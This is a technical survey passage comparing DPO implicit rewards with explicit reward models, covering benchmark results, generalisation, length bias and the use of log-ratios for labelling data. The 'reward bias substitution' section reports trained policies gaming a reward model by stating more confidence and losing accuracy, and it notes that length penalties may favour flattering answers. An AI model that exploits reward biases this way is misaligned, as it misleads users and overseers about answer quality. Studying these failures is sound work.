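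Guessing scores 50%, but the best possible score is often well below 100%. If 80% of people prefer one answer, even the true reward agrees with a single label only 80% of the time. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) puts the ceiling for several older test sets at 60–70%, a limit caused by disagreement between annotators. An accuracy of 65% could therefore be poor or close to the maximum, depending on the test set.

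An explicit reward model trained on the same pairs, from the same starting model and with the same loss, provides a baseline for judging the implicit reward. Noisy labels and gaps in the data affect both rewards, but the two differ in how they compute a score. The explicit model applies a linear layer to the language model's internal representation of the whole answer, while the implicit reward is calculated from the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

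### Leaderboard scores

RewardBench was the first large comparison of implicit and explicit rewards. It has 2,985 pairs of answers on chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning, plus older test sets, which count for half as much in the overall score. In the code pairs, the chosen program works and the rejected one has a bug. The 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model, trained with DPO, scored 76.1 overall, while ArmoRM, an explicit reward model with 8 billion parameters, scored 89.0. On the older test sets alone, they scored 52.8 and 74.3.

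Lambert and colleagues also scored DPO models by the policy's log-probability alone, without the reference. The table shows four of the 14 models, with averages over the four main parts of the benchmark.

| Model | With reference | Without reference | Change on safety | Change on reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 82.2 | 64.2 | −35.3 | −1.6 |
| Tülu 2 DPO 13B | 78.8 | 62.9 | −36.5 | +2.2 |
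| Zephyr 7B β | 75.4 | 64.5 | −18.3 | +0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5 7B Chat | 71.3 | 66.8 | −27.9 | +3.9 |

Without the reference model, average accuracy fell by between 4.5 and 18 points for all 14 models, but accuracy on reasoning barely changed. Many of the code pairs in the reasoning category differ by only one or two tokens, and a language model probably assigns correct code a higher probability than the same code with a bug, so the policy's probability may be enough there. Using the wrong reference, a similar model with a different base, lowered accuracy to about chance.

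Later benchmarks give conflicting results on whether implicit or explicit rewards are better. *RM-Bench* (2024), which tests whether a reward can distinguish substance from style, found that DPO models did better than standard explicit reward models. One leading explicit model, Skywork-Reward, scored 46.6%, below chance, when style favored the wrong answer. In *RMGAP* (2026), which covers more varied preferences, the implicit reward of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 DPO model averaged 55.4, compared with 68.0 for an explicit Skywork model of the same size. The models on these leaderboards were trained on different data, so we can't tell from their scores whether the log-ratio itself is at fault.

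### The same data for both rewards

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained both kinds of reward on the same pairs. They used three language models and three training datasets: Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, conversations from the Chatbot Arena website, and UltraFeedback. They tested each reward on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on five others, which included the two datasets it hadn't trained on, a third collection of chat answers, summaries, and answers written with a web browser. Averaged over the three training datasets, the accuracies were:

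| Model | Own dataset, implicit | Own dataset, explicit | Other datasets, implicit | Other datasets, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 73.4% | 74.5% | 60.3% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 78.8% | 77.8% | 66.1% | 67.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 77.8% | 77.6% | 64.1% | 67.3% |

The explicit reward won 52% of the comparisons on familiar data, effectively a tie, and over 90% on the other datasets. Lin and colleagues report that the implicit reward was 3% less accurate on average under such shifts in the data, and 7% less accurate at most.

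The explicit reward's lead is less uniform on individual test sets. For Gemma 2B, it was ahead in 11 of the 15 combinations of training and test dataset, but behind, for instance, when both rewards were trained on Arena conversations and tested on UltraFeedback pairs. The explicit models were also trained for one pass over the data and the DPO models for two, because a search on UltraFeedback had found these settings best for each. Those settings may not be best for unfamiliar data.

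The explicit reward did better than the implicit reward in two further tests with Gemma 2B, each of which changed one thing. The first test kept the UltraFeedback prompts but used answers written by Llama 3 models and labelled by GPT-4. In the second, the rewards were trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles.

To see whether a few points of accuracy matter for training, Lin and colleagues used each reward to label new data. A DPO-trained Gemma 2B wrote eight answers to each of a new set of prompts, and they trained it with DPO on the answers the reward scored highest and lowest. They did this twice. The model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval had been 5.88 before any preference training and 10.09 after the first DPO run. It rose to 13.86 with labels from the explicit reward and to 11.13 with labels from the implicit reward. Sampling error on such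 a win rate is around one point, so the gap of 2.7 points is fairly good, though not overwhelming, evidence of a real difference. The implicit reward was also at a disadvantage in this test because it came from the same policy that wrote the answers.

### Is a generator harder to train than a judge?

One explanation for the gap is that a DPO model has to write answers as well as judge them, and writing a correct proof is usually harder than checking one. If the implicit reward could learn to judge answers only by learning to write them, it would judge less accurately than an explicit reward model on hard tasks.

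Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, prove that this reasoning fails. They call a reward a verifier with margin δ if every correct answer scores at least δ higher than every incorrect one. Starting from any reference model, they construct a policy whose implicit reward is a verifier and whose total probability of answering correctly is at most

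exp(δ/β) × the reference model's probability of answering correctly

The construction multiplies the probability of every correct answer by exp(δ/β), then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose β = 0.1, δ = 1, and the reference model solves a problem once in a trillion attempts. The policy then solves it about once in 45 million attempts, so it is still useless as a problem solver. Yet every correct answer has a log-ratio 10 higher than every incorrect one, so the implicit reward ranks all correct answers above all incorrect ones.

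At β = 0.01 and δ = 1, the factor exp(δ/β) is about 10⁴³, so the bound no longer rules out a capable generator. But any positive margin is enough for reward accuracy, and a small margin keeps the factor small. More importantly, the theorem shows only that such a policy exists, not that training finds it.

Razin and colleagues ran an experiment on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking whether a route is a Hamiltonian cycle is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. They generated networks of 10 points, each with at least one such cycle. For each network, the chosen answer was an ordering of the points that forms a Hamiltonian cycle, and the rejected answer was an ordering that doesn't. They trained Pythia 1B on 1,000 of these pairs and tested it on 200. The implicit reward ranked 99.3% of the test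 pairs correctly, and the explicit reward 98.0%. The DPO policy wrote one answer for each of the 1,200 networks, and none of them was a Hamiltonian cycle.

Only 20 of the 3.6 million possible orderings of 10 points describe any given cycle, so random guessing would also have found almost nothing in 1,200 tries. The policy had evidently learned to recognise cycles without learning to produce them. This contradicts the general argument that an implicit reward must be bad at judging answers its policy can't write. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty of writing answers may still explain why RLHF sometimes produces better policies than DPO.

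### Tokens and representations

In their own explanation, Razin and colleagues examine how one training step affects the rewards of other answers. A language model's main network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden representation h, and its output layer turns h into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. To keep the algebra manageable, the researchers assume that the main network stays fixed and that training changes only the output layer.

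An explicit reward is u · h(x, y), where u is a list of trained weights. After one step on a training pair, the explicit reward of another answer z to the same or a different prompt changes by

η · g · h(z) · ( h(y⁺) − h(y⁻) )

Here η is the learning rate and g is the pair's weight in the gradient. The reward rises if the representation of z is more like the chosen answer's than the rejected answer's. The words in z affect the reward only through this representation.

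For the implicit reward, the change is a sum over every position in z and every position in the two training answers. Each term multiplies the similarity of the two preceding contexts by a coefficient. For a token a in z and a token b in the chosen answer, the coefficient is

ρ = match − p(a) − p(b) + overlap

The match is 1 if a and b are the same token and 0 otherwise. The policy gives a the probability p(a) in b's context and gives b the probability p(b) in a's context. The overlap is the sum, over all tokens in the vocabulary, of the token's probability in one context times its probability in the other. Terms for the chosen answer are added, and terms for the rejected answer are subtracted.

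Suppose that in both contexts the policy gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, "certainly" 0.4 and one other token 0.1. The overlap is 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.42. If the chosen answer has "yes" in this position, the coefficient for another "yes" is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.42 = 0.42. For "certainly" it is 0 − 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.42 = −0.48. Where the contexts are similar, rewarding "yes" therefore lowers the reward of "certainly", although they mean the same thing. Raising the probability of one word takes probability from other words that fit the same place in the sentence, often most of all from its synonyms.

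If every answer is a single token and only the output weights are trained, the DPO loss changes only the weights of tokens that appear in the training answers. On any given prompt, the log-probabilities of two tokens that never appeared change by the same amount. Their implicit rewards therefore stay equal however long training lasts, and accuracy on such pairs stays at 50%. An explicit reward can still rank them correctly if their representations differ in the same way as those of the training answers. This is a limiting case, because real answers share most of their tokens and real training changes the whole network.

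Razin and colleagues also tested two simpler explanations for the gap. The gap remained when they trained explicit rewards on the representations at every token instead of only the last, and when they trained implicit rewards without a reference model.

### Paraphrases and translations

Razin and colleagues first tested this account on the statements about agreeableness that Im and Li had used. The chosen answers agreed with the statement in one of four wordings, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected answers disagreed in one of four others, such as "My judgement: never". After training, both rewards ranked these answers perfectly, even on new statements. The researchers then reworded the answers, using phrases such as "My response would be certainly" to agree and "I lean toward nope" to disagree. The explicit reward's accuracy stayed at 100%, but the implicit reward's fell to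 2%.

A score so far below 50% means that the ranking was reversed, which fits the negative coefficients above. The wording may have made the reversal worse. Two of the four rejected answers in training began with "My", as did both of the new agreeing answers, while none of the training answers began with "I". A reward that had only learned to give lower scores to answers beginning with "My" would rank nearly every new pair incorrectly. Particular tokens would still be causing the failure, but this result doesn't show that paraphrasing normally reverses an implicit reward.

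The larger test used six instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward on UltraFeedback and tested them on its held-out pairs, on versions of those pairs that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated into French and Spanish, and on mathematics and code. They then repeated the experiment, training on RewardMATH, a dataset of mathematical solutions. This time they used mathematics pairs from RewardBench to test new wording, and chat and code to test new domains.

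| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrases and translations | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench mathematics | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit rewards are less robust to changes of wording, but the UltraFeedback results support this only in part. Rewording lowered the explicit reward's accuracy by 8.7 points and the implicit reward's by 4.4, so the implicit reward was less accurate on reworded answers mainly because it was less accurate to begin with. They argue that ordinary held-out pairs already involve a change of wording, since new answers express familiar qualities in new words. That is plausible,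 but Lin and colleagues found almost no gap in accuracy between the two rewards on held-out pairs, including those from UltraFeedback with Mistral.

The RewardMATH rows show a much clearer failure. Both rewards were nearly perfect on held-out pairs, but on other mathematics the implicit reward's accuracy fell to chance while the explicit reward's stayed near 99%. However, the two tests differed in more than wording. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, people wrote the correct solutions and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so the source of an answer may have raised or lowered either reward's accuracy.

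### Do implicit rewards always generalise worse?

After training on UltraFeedback, the implicit reward scored 10 points higher than the explicit reward on mathematics and code, so implicit rewards don't always generalise worse. Razin and colleagues don't know why and leave the question to future work. The explicit reward has no special advantage when the new domain differs in meaning as well as wording, but that would better explain equal scores than a lower score for the explicit reward.

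The lead isn't dependable either. Lin and colleagues had tested their Gemma 2B rewards on the reasoning part of RewardBench, which also consists of mathematics and code:

| Trained on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 83.0% | 71.7% |
| Helpful and Harmless dialogues | 70.3% | 65.0% |
| Arena conversations | 62.0% | 73.6% |

With UltraFeedback, the same training data as in Razin and colleagues' test, the explicit reward scored 11 points higher than the implicit one. The implicit rewards scored about 72% in both works, while the explicit ones ranged from 62% to 83%. The two works used different models and some different test pairs, so we can't tell which difference mattered. For chat data, the explicit reward is the safer choice when the answers or prompts will change. For mathematics and code, which reward scores higher depends on the training run, and only testing the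 two actual rewards can show which is better.

### Length

A reward that follows tokens is also exposed to their number, because the log-ratio of an answer is a sum:

log-ratio = Σ log( π(yₜ | x, earlier tokens) / ref(yₜ | x, earlier tokens) )

Suppose the policy gives each token of an answer 2% more probability than the reference does. An answer of 100 tokens then has a log-ratio of about 2, and one of 300 tokens has a log-ratio of about 6. At β = 0.1, the longer answer's implicit reward is 0.4 higher, which gives it a 60% predicted chance of being preferred, even if the extra 200 tokens add nothing. If the policy instead gives each token 2% less probability, the longer answer's reward is lower by about the same amount.

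Extra length tends to raise the implicit reward of answers in the policy's style and lower it for answers in the reference model's style. This is because the average log-ratio of the next token, like that of a whole answer, is never negative when the policy writes it and never positive when the reference model does. Dividing by the number of tokens removes this effect, but DPO fitted the sum, so the average no longer gives preference odds. Explicit reward models don't sum scores over tokens, but they can still learn from the labels that longer is better.

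Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, first measured how this affects policies. Chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in the Helpful and Harmless dialogues, and 37.9 and 35.2 in the Reddit summaries. After DPO, Pythia 2.8B wrote answers about twice as long as the chosen or rejected ones, and many were longer than almost anything in the data. Smaller values of β made the answers longer. A policy's own answers have a positive implicit reward on average, so this reward gives credit to texts of a length that labellers hardly ever compared.

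Their remedy subtracts a penalty of α per token from the reward in the RLHF objective. Repeating the DPO derivation gives

loss = −log σ( β × log-ratio gap + α × ( |y⁺| − |y⁻| ) )

where |y| is the number of tokens. If the chosen answer is longer, the second term explains part of the label and the policy has less to learn from the pair. It also changes the meaning of the implicit reward. With a perfect fit, β times the log-ratio now equals people's reward minus α × |y|, plus a constant for the prompt. At α = 0.01, one of the values that Park and colleagues used, an answer with 100 extra tokens gets 1 less than people's preferences would give it. Anyone who wants the preference odds has to add the penalty back.

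The penalty kept answers close in length to those of the fine-tuned starting model. At the same β, GPT-4 rated the penalised policies' dialogues slightly higher and their summaries slightly lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. The penalised policies did better when answers were equally long. One with a small β matched the answer length of an ordinary policy with β = 0.5, and its win rate was nearly 20 points higher for dialogues and 15 for summaries. It had also moved further from the reference model, so length is only a small part of what the KL divergence measures.

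### Removing one bias can feed another

Shorter answers aren't necessarily better. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B by reinforcement learning, using an explicit reward model's score minus a length penalty as the reward. The table compares results with no penalty and with the strongest penalty, each averaged over four runs.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
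|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence that the model states | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the damage. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. When the correction stops the policy from gaining reward through length, the policy learns to exploit another feature that the reward model also overrates. Removing expressions of doubt shortens an answer, which reduces the penalty, and reward models also tend to score confident answers higher. The rise in confidence is small compared with the fall in accuracy, though, and some of that fall may come from leaving too much out.

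Length can also be tied to flattery, so a length penalty could favour flattering answers. Eight models wrote 14,375 answers to people who had described a personal conflict and whom other Reddit users had judged to be at fault. The answers that took the person's side were 125 characters shorter on average.

Testing the corrected reward on a fixed set of pairs can't detect the problem. Lamparth and colleagues prove this with an example in which only the reference model varies, while the test answers, their true rewards, and their rewards before and after the correction stay the same. Depending on the reference model, the correction succeeds, succeeds but strengthens a second bias, strengthens a second bias and makes the answers worse, or makes the answers worse without affecting other biases. The optimal policy depends on the reference model, so a different reference leads to different answers.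 The fixed test set contains none of these answers, and every score computed on it, including reward accuracy, is the same in all four cases.

They also prove that a developer can tell the outcomes apart by measuring the true reward and the other biases on answers from policies optimised before and after the correction. They surveyed 30 published methods and found none that reported all of these measurements. Twelve showed that the policy's answers had improved, but not what had happened to the other biases. The theory also covers DPO, but the training experiment used an explicit reward, so it doesn't show how often correcting an implicit reward has the same effect.

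The way a correction is measured can also make it look better than it is. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published method that removes the correlation between reward and length. With all prompts pooled, the average size of the correlation fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest of the five reward models now favoured shorter answers, and for three of them this bias was stronger than their original length bias in either direction. An implicit reward is meaningful only for comparing answers to the same prompt, so the within-prompt result is the relevant one.

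### A test plan

The plan needs both rewards, trained on the same pairs, and about 1,000 test pairs of each kind. If the two rewards disagree on a fifth of 1,000 pairs, the difference in their accuracy has a standard error of 1.4 points, which is barely small enough to detect the 3-point gap that Lin and colleagues found.

| Test pairs | Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Held out, same source | Both rewards do badly | The labels are noisy or too few |
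| Held out, same source | Only the implicit reward does badly | It depends on particular tokens, or the policy can't express the reward |
| Both answers paraphrased | Only the implicit reward falls | It follows the wording |
| Both answers paraphrased | Both rewards fall | The labels depended on style, or the paraphrases changed the quality |
| Equal length | Accuracy falls towards 50% | Length was doing much of the work |
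| New domain | Both rewards fall | The training pairs don't cover what matters there |
| New domain | Only one reward falls | The difference lies in how that reward generalises, so use the other one there |

Testing on held-out pairs comes first because the later results mean little without it, but it only shows whether the reward learned the preferences of one dataset. Results on other datasets can differ sharply. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained strong explicit reward models on labels from weaker ones. With one method, a Llama model scored 15.7 points below its weak teacher on held-out pairs from the training dataset, but 10.0 and 6.3 points above it on two other datasets. The reverse also happened, with gains on the training dataset's held-out pairs and losses on other datasets.

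The same model should paraphrase both answers in a pair, since paraphrasing only one would give the pair two different sources. People or an independent judge should then relabel a sample to check that the better answer is still better. If accuracy falls below 50%, the first check should be for words that the new chosen answers share with the rejected answers in the training data, like "My" in the agreeableness test.

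A reward can weaken without becoming less accurate. If paraphrasing shrinks a reward gap from 2 to 0.2, the ranking stays correct, but the predicted probability that the better answer is preferred drops from 88% to 55%. *Reward Auditor* compares these probabilities before and after each of 10 kinds of change, such as typing errors or a different format. It divides the average drop by the standard deviation of the drops and tests whether the drop could be due to chance. The method suits implicit rewards if the developer computes them with the β used in training.

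Checking whether the reward relies on length takes two sets of answer pairs. In the first, the two answers in each pair have nearly equal numbers of tokens. In the second, the worse answer is longer in half the pairs and shorter in the other half. If the reward usually scores the better answer higher in the first set but in only one half of the second, it tracks quality but gives length too much weight, and a length penalty may help. If it also fails on the first set, it tracks quality poorly even when length is nearly equal, so a length penalty would do little to help.

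If the reward will choose training data or guide a policy, the last test is to try this on a small scale. The developer can have two different reference models write, say, 16 answers to each prompt, keep the one with the highest reward, and compare it with a random one from the same 16. Judges who can't see the reward should rate the correctness of both, and the developer should record each answer's length, stated confidence and agreement with the user. After any correction to the reward, the developer has to repeat the comparison with all of these measures, not just the one the correction was meant to change.

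## Use the log-ratio as a score between any two models

The log-ratio is defined for any two language models that give every answer a positive probability, even if neither was trained with DPO. Developers use such ratios to label answers, select training data, grade single reasoning steps and find out what fine-tuning changed, but only some of these uses require the ratio to measure preference.

### Every model is optimal for some reward

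Call the two models M and R, choose any β, and define the reward r(y) = β log( M(y) / R(y) ). With R as the reference, the formula for the optimal policy gives

R(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) = R(y) · M(y) / R(y) = M(y)

These values already sum to one, so M is exactly the KL-penalised optimum for r. The calculation doesn't depend on how M and R were trained or on what people prefer.

The log-ratio works equally well as a score with the models swapped. In the three-answer example with β = 1, the ratio of the DPO policy to the starting model ranks C first, as people do. The starting model is also the optimum relative to the DPO policy, for rewards of 0.47, −0.22 and −0.92, which rank the answers in the opposite order.

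Rafailov and colleagues derive the optimum "under any reward function", so the identity holds whether the reward is good or bad. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (2023) accepts this and calls the resulting reward a "behavior delta". Its method multiplies a large pretrained model's probabilities by the ratio of a small fine-tuned model's probabilities to those of a small pretrained one, then rescales the result. This carries over to the large model whatever fine-tuning changed in the small one, so the method doesn't depend on the ratio measuring preference.

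Other papers draw stronger conclusions from the identity. *Portable Reward Tuning* (2025) says that the log-ratio is "expected to be" a reward reflecting the preferences of the task. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) cites the identity to justify treating models trained by supervised fine-tuning or DPO as having learned the reward in their data. The identity can't support that conclusion, because it would also hold for a model trained on randomly shuffled labels. Evidence for it has to come from how developers made the two models and from tests of the score.

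### Labelling answers with a stronger and a weaker model

In *Dr. SoW*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested the log-ratio between many pairs of existing models as a way to label preference data. They put a stronger model in the numerator and a weaker one in the denominator, and marked the answer with the higher log-ratio as chosen. The two models only score the answers, whereas in training on strong-versus-weak pairs, the models write the answers.

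They tested 221 model pairs on RewardBench, 100 from the Llama 3 8B family and 121 from the Mistral 7B family. They measured each model's strength by its Arena-Hard score. The labels became more accurate as the gap in strength widened, and were about 50% accurate when the gap was near zero.

This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. The study used 10 Llama and 11 Mistral models, and the pair counts of 100 and 121 are the squares of those numbers, so the pairs apparently include every model over itself and every pair in both orders. A model over itself gives every answer a score of zero, so its accuracy is always 50%. Swapping two models reverses every ranking, which turns an accuracy of 70% into 30%. The plot would therefore show a strong correlation even if every stronger-over-weaker pair had an accuracy of 70%, regardless of the gap between the two models.

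With a base model or a fine-tuned model in the denominator, nearly every preference-tuned numerator gave a useful score, whether it was trained with DPO, SimPO, KTO or another method. An exception was Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had the highest Arena-Hard score of the Llama models but was a poor numerator. Xu and colleagues suggest that its strength came from more intensive supervised fine-tuning. It also didn't start from the fine-tuned checkpoint that the other preference-tuned Llama models shared, so its ratio to those models contained more unrelated differences.

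They also tested models from successive rounds of DPO, where each round's starting policy was its reference. The base model was a better denominator than the reference from the latest round, and they conclude that DPO's implicit reward is suboptimal. A simpler explanation is that log-ratios add up along a chain of models:

log( DPO / base ) = log( DPO / fine-tuned ) + log( fine-tuned / base )

The ratio to the latest reference contains only the last round's change, while the ratio to the base model contains every round's. Adding stages helps if they carry preference and hurts if they don't. The main RewardBench results, from three Mistral 7B models, include a case where it hurt:

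| Score | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO over fine-tuned | 92.2 | 60.5 | 82.4 | 73.8 | 77.2 |
| DPO over base | 89.9 | 65.6 | 62.8 | 71.9 | 71.9 |
| Fine-tuned over base | 79.6 | 65.6 | 52.8 | 70.0 | 67.0 |
| DPO over fine-tuned, with added prompts | 93.9 | 56.8 | 91.0 | 88.0 | 82.6 |
| DPO model as a prompted judge | 53.0 | 49.5 | 48.3 | 52.1 | 50.0 |

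The change from base to fine-tuned model was nearly useless for judging safety, and including it cut the safety score by about 20 points, so the weakest available denominator isn't always the best one. The last row shows that the ratio can contain information that doesn't appear in a model's output when it is prompted to judge. The best pair was also the closest to an ordinary DPO implicit reward. The labels needed no new annotation, but they relied on earlier preference training.

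The "added prompts" are instructions and a worked example placed before the user's prompt when both models score an answer. Another model sorts each prompt into safety, mathematics and code, or general chat, and general chat gets no additions. The added prompts raised the overall score from 77.2 to 82.6. The single sentence "You are a helpful AI assistant" raised it to 80.1, almost entirely by improving the reasoning score, so about half the gain didn't depend on describing what people prefer. The safety instructions did matter, raising the safety score to 91.0. Xu and colleagues chose their wording after comparing versions on RewardBench itself, which could inflate the result, but safety instructions tuned automatically on another dataset did almost as well.

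The log-ratio can even compare a model with itself, with only the instructions differing. One experiment compared a model's probability of an answer with and without safety instructions. This scored 82.3 on safety but only 50 to 58 on everything else. The ratio measured the effect of the instructions, which concerned only safety.

To test the labels in training, they trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with SimPO on pairs of its own answers. The chosen answer in each pair was the highest-scoring of 32, and the rejected answer was picked at random.

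| Source of labels | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | Average answer length, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.9 | 22.3 | 596 |
| Fine-tuned over base | 23.3 | 23.5 | 564 |
| DPO over fine-tuned | 39.9 | 34.6 | 571 |
| DPO over fine-tuned, prompts sorted by topic | 40.7 | 37.4 | 643 |
| DPO over fine-tuned, safety prompt everywhere | 30.0 | 39.4 | 777 |
| ArmoRM, an explicit reward model | 55.2 | 30.6 | 475 |

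The ratio of fine-tuned to base model matched 67% of RewardBench's labels, yet training on labels produced by this ratio barely improved the policy. Labels from the DPO ratio were much more useful. Xu and colleagues say their method outperforms leading reward classifiers. It did on Arena-Hard, but on AlpacaEval 2 ArmoRM was ahead by more than 14 points. Length may explain part of the difference, since the policy with the highest Arena-Hard score also gave the longest answers.

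### Selecting training pairs by their reward gap

The implicit reward can also help choose which existing labels to train on. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, scored every pair in four datasets with a Llama 3 8B model trained by several rounds of DPO, using its fine-tuned checkpoint as the reference. They kept the 10% of pairs with the lowest implicit reward gap (chosen minus rejected). They then used these pairs to train an explicit reward model based on Gemma 2 2B and a DPO policy that started from the fine-tuned Tülu 3 8B model.

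Their justification is that among pairs with positive gaps, the DPO gradient gives the most weight to those near zero, where the model is undecided. But the procedure sorts by the signed gap, so it first takes the pairs with the most negative gaps, where the selecting model most strongly disagrees with the label. If that model disagrees with a quarter of the labels, which would be ordinary for an implicit reward, the lowest 10% contains no undecided pairs unless the gaps are very small. The gradient argument also describes the selecting model, not the new DPO policy being trained, which starts with equal weight on every pair.

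The table compares the selected tenth with a random tenth and the full dataset. It shows overall RewardBench accuracy for reward models and length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 for policies.

| Dataset | Reward model: selected | Random | Full | Policy: selected | Random | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6 | 68.8 | 70.1 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Skywork | 75.9 | 71.9 | 78.1 | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 |
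| UltraFeedback | 73.3 | 70.2 | 73.9 | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 75.2 | 73.9 | 75.6 | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 |

The selected pairs beat a random tenth of the data in all eight comparisons. Each lead for policies is within sampling error, but their consistency suggests a real effect. The selected pairs did well for policies compared with the full data, and slightly worse for reward models on three of the four datasets. The drop was mostly in reasoning. With Skywork, the reward model's reasoning accuracy was 61% after training on the selected pairs, 63% on random ones and 84% on the full dataset.

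Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the selected data may inherit the selecting model's biases. But for this purpose, the implicit reward only has to select pairs that are useful for training another model, and these could include pairs that the selecting model confidently ranks incorrectly. A strong disagreement between the implicit reward and the label could also mean that the label is wrong, so it makes sense to read a sample of the most negative pairs before training on them.

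### Scores for tokens, prefixes and turns

An answer's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens, so one could try to use each term as a score for its token, or the sum so far as a score for an unfinished answer. Such scores could help in training models to reason by showing where a solution went wrong without anyone labelling the steps.

Consider a three-step solution with an error in its second step and a total log-ratio of −6. The steps could contribute 0, −6 and 0, or −2 each, or 3, −1 and −8. The first split gives the lowest score to the step with the error, the second scores every step equally, and the third gives the lowest score to the last step. The loss is the same in all three cases because it depends only on the total. Only the model's training on other answers favours one split over another.

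A perfect fit over every possible answer would settle the split, but the partial sum still wouldn't be the average reward of the answers that could follow. Adding up the optimal policy's probabilities for all the ways to finish a prefix gives

β × log-ratio of prefix = β log( average of exp(reward/β) ) − β log Z

where the average runs over the reference model's own continuations. Suppose a correct solution has a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The reference model goes on to solve the problem 50% of the time after one opening and 10% of the time after another. The average rewards differ by 0.40. With β = 0.1, the two partial sums differ by only 0.16, because the optimal policy can steer towards correct continuations even where the reference model seldom finds them.

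Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, train the partial sums directly. They sample solutions, check the final answers, and divide the scaled log-ratio of the first t tokens by t:

v(t) = (β/t) × log-ratio of the first t tokens

loss for a correct solution = average over t of −log σ( v(t) − m )

loss for a wrong solution = average over t of −log σ( −v(t) − m )

Here m is a margin that separates the two groups. Every prefix of a correct solution is labelled "correct", even if the prefix contains a poor step. This makes sense if v(t) represents the chance of eventual success. When half the sampled solutions that share an opening are correct, training moves that opening's score towards zero. The chance of success also depends on which policy completes the solution, so the model needs new samples as that policy changes. Gao and colleagues note that, because of the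 margin and the balanced training data, σ(v) isn't a calibrated probability.

They compared their prefix model with DPO's implicit reward and with Q-RM, an explicit reward model. The ProcessBench results are F1 scores for locating errors in mathematical reasoning. The other columns give average accuracy when each model picks the best of 4, 16 or 64 whole solutions.

| Model | Locating errors: DPO | Prefix | Explicit | Picking solutions: DPO | Prefix | Explicit |
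|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 27.8 | 39.1 | 38.2 | 26.3 | 28.1 | 27.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4 | 45.6 | 45.3 | 46.7 | 46.8 | 47.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 27.5 | 34.0 | 27.3 | 7.7 | 8.6 | 8.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.9 | 38.3 | 37.7 | 19.9 | 20.7 | 19.7 |

DPO's reward was nearly as good as the prefix model at picking whole solutions but clearly worse at locating errors. We would expect this if its total over a solution is informative but the way that total is split among the steps is not. But the ProcessBench solutions are also formatted differently from the training data, so part of the gap may come from poor generalisation. The ProcessBench scores use only the current step's log-ratio, which worked better for every implicit model than the sum of the log-ratios so far, so the prefix model's advantage there comes from a quantity that its loss doesn't train directly.

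Poor token scores can make reinforcement learning less effective. Compared with using only a check of the final answer, adding credit from DPO's token log-ratios lowered average accuracy for two of the four models. Adding credit from the prefix model raised average accuracy for all four, though by only 0.1 points for Llama 3.2 3B.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, address a different problem, which arises when comparing tokens from two answers. DPO's partition function cancels only because both answers share a prompt, but after the first token they usually have different prefixes, each with its own partition function. The gap in value between the next tokens is

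β × ( gap in token log-ratios ) + β × ( log Z of chosen prefix − log Z of rejected prefix )

One version of the method trains a small extra network to predict log Z for each prefix. A second version instead uses an estimate of the KL divergence between the reference model and the policy after each prefix.

The correction is sound, but the labels still apply only to whole answers. The method assumes that at each position, the chosen answer's next token is preferred to the rejected answer's, and it multiplies these token preferences to get the preference between longer passages. The products aren't consistent probabilities. If two answers have two tokens each and every token comparison is even, each answer is preferred to the other with probability 0.25, so the two probabilities add up to 0.5 when they should add up to 1.

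The trained policies beat DPO on average over six benchmarks. The two versions scored 61.0 and 60.7 with Mistral 7B, against 59.3 for DPO, and 70.4 and 70.5 with Llama 3 8B, against 66.2. The benchmarks measure the policies' abilities, so they don't show whether the token scores identify good and bad tokens.

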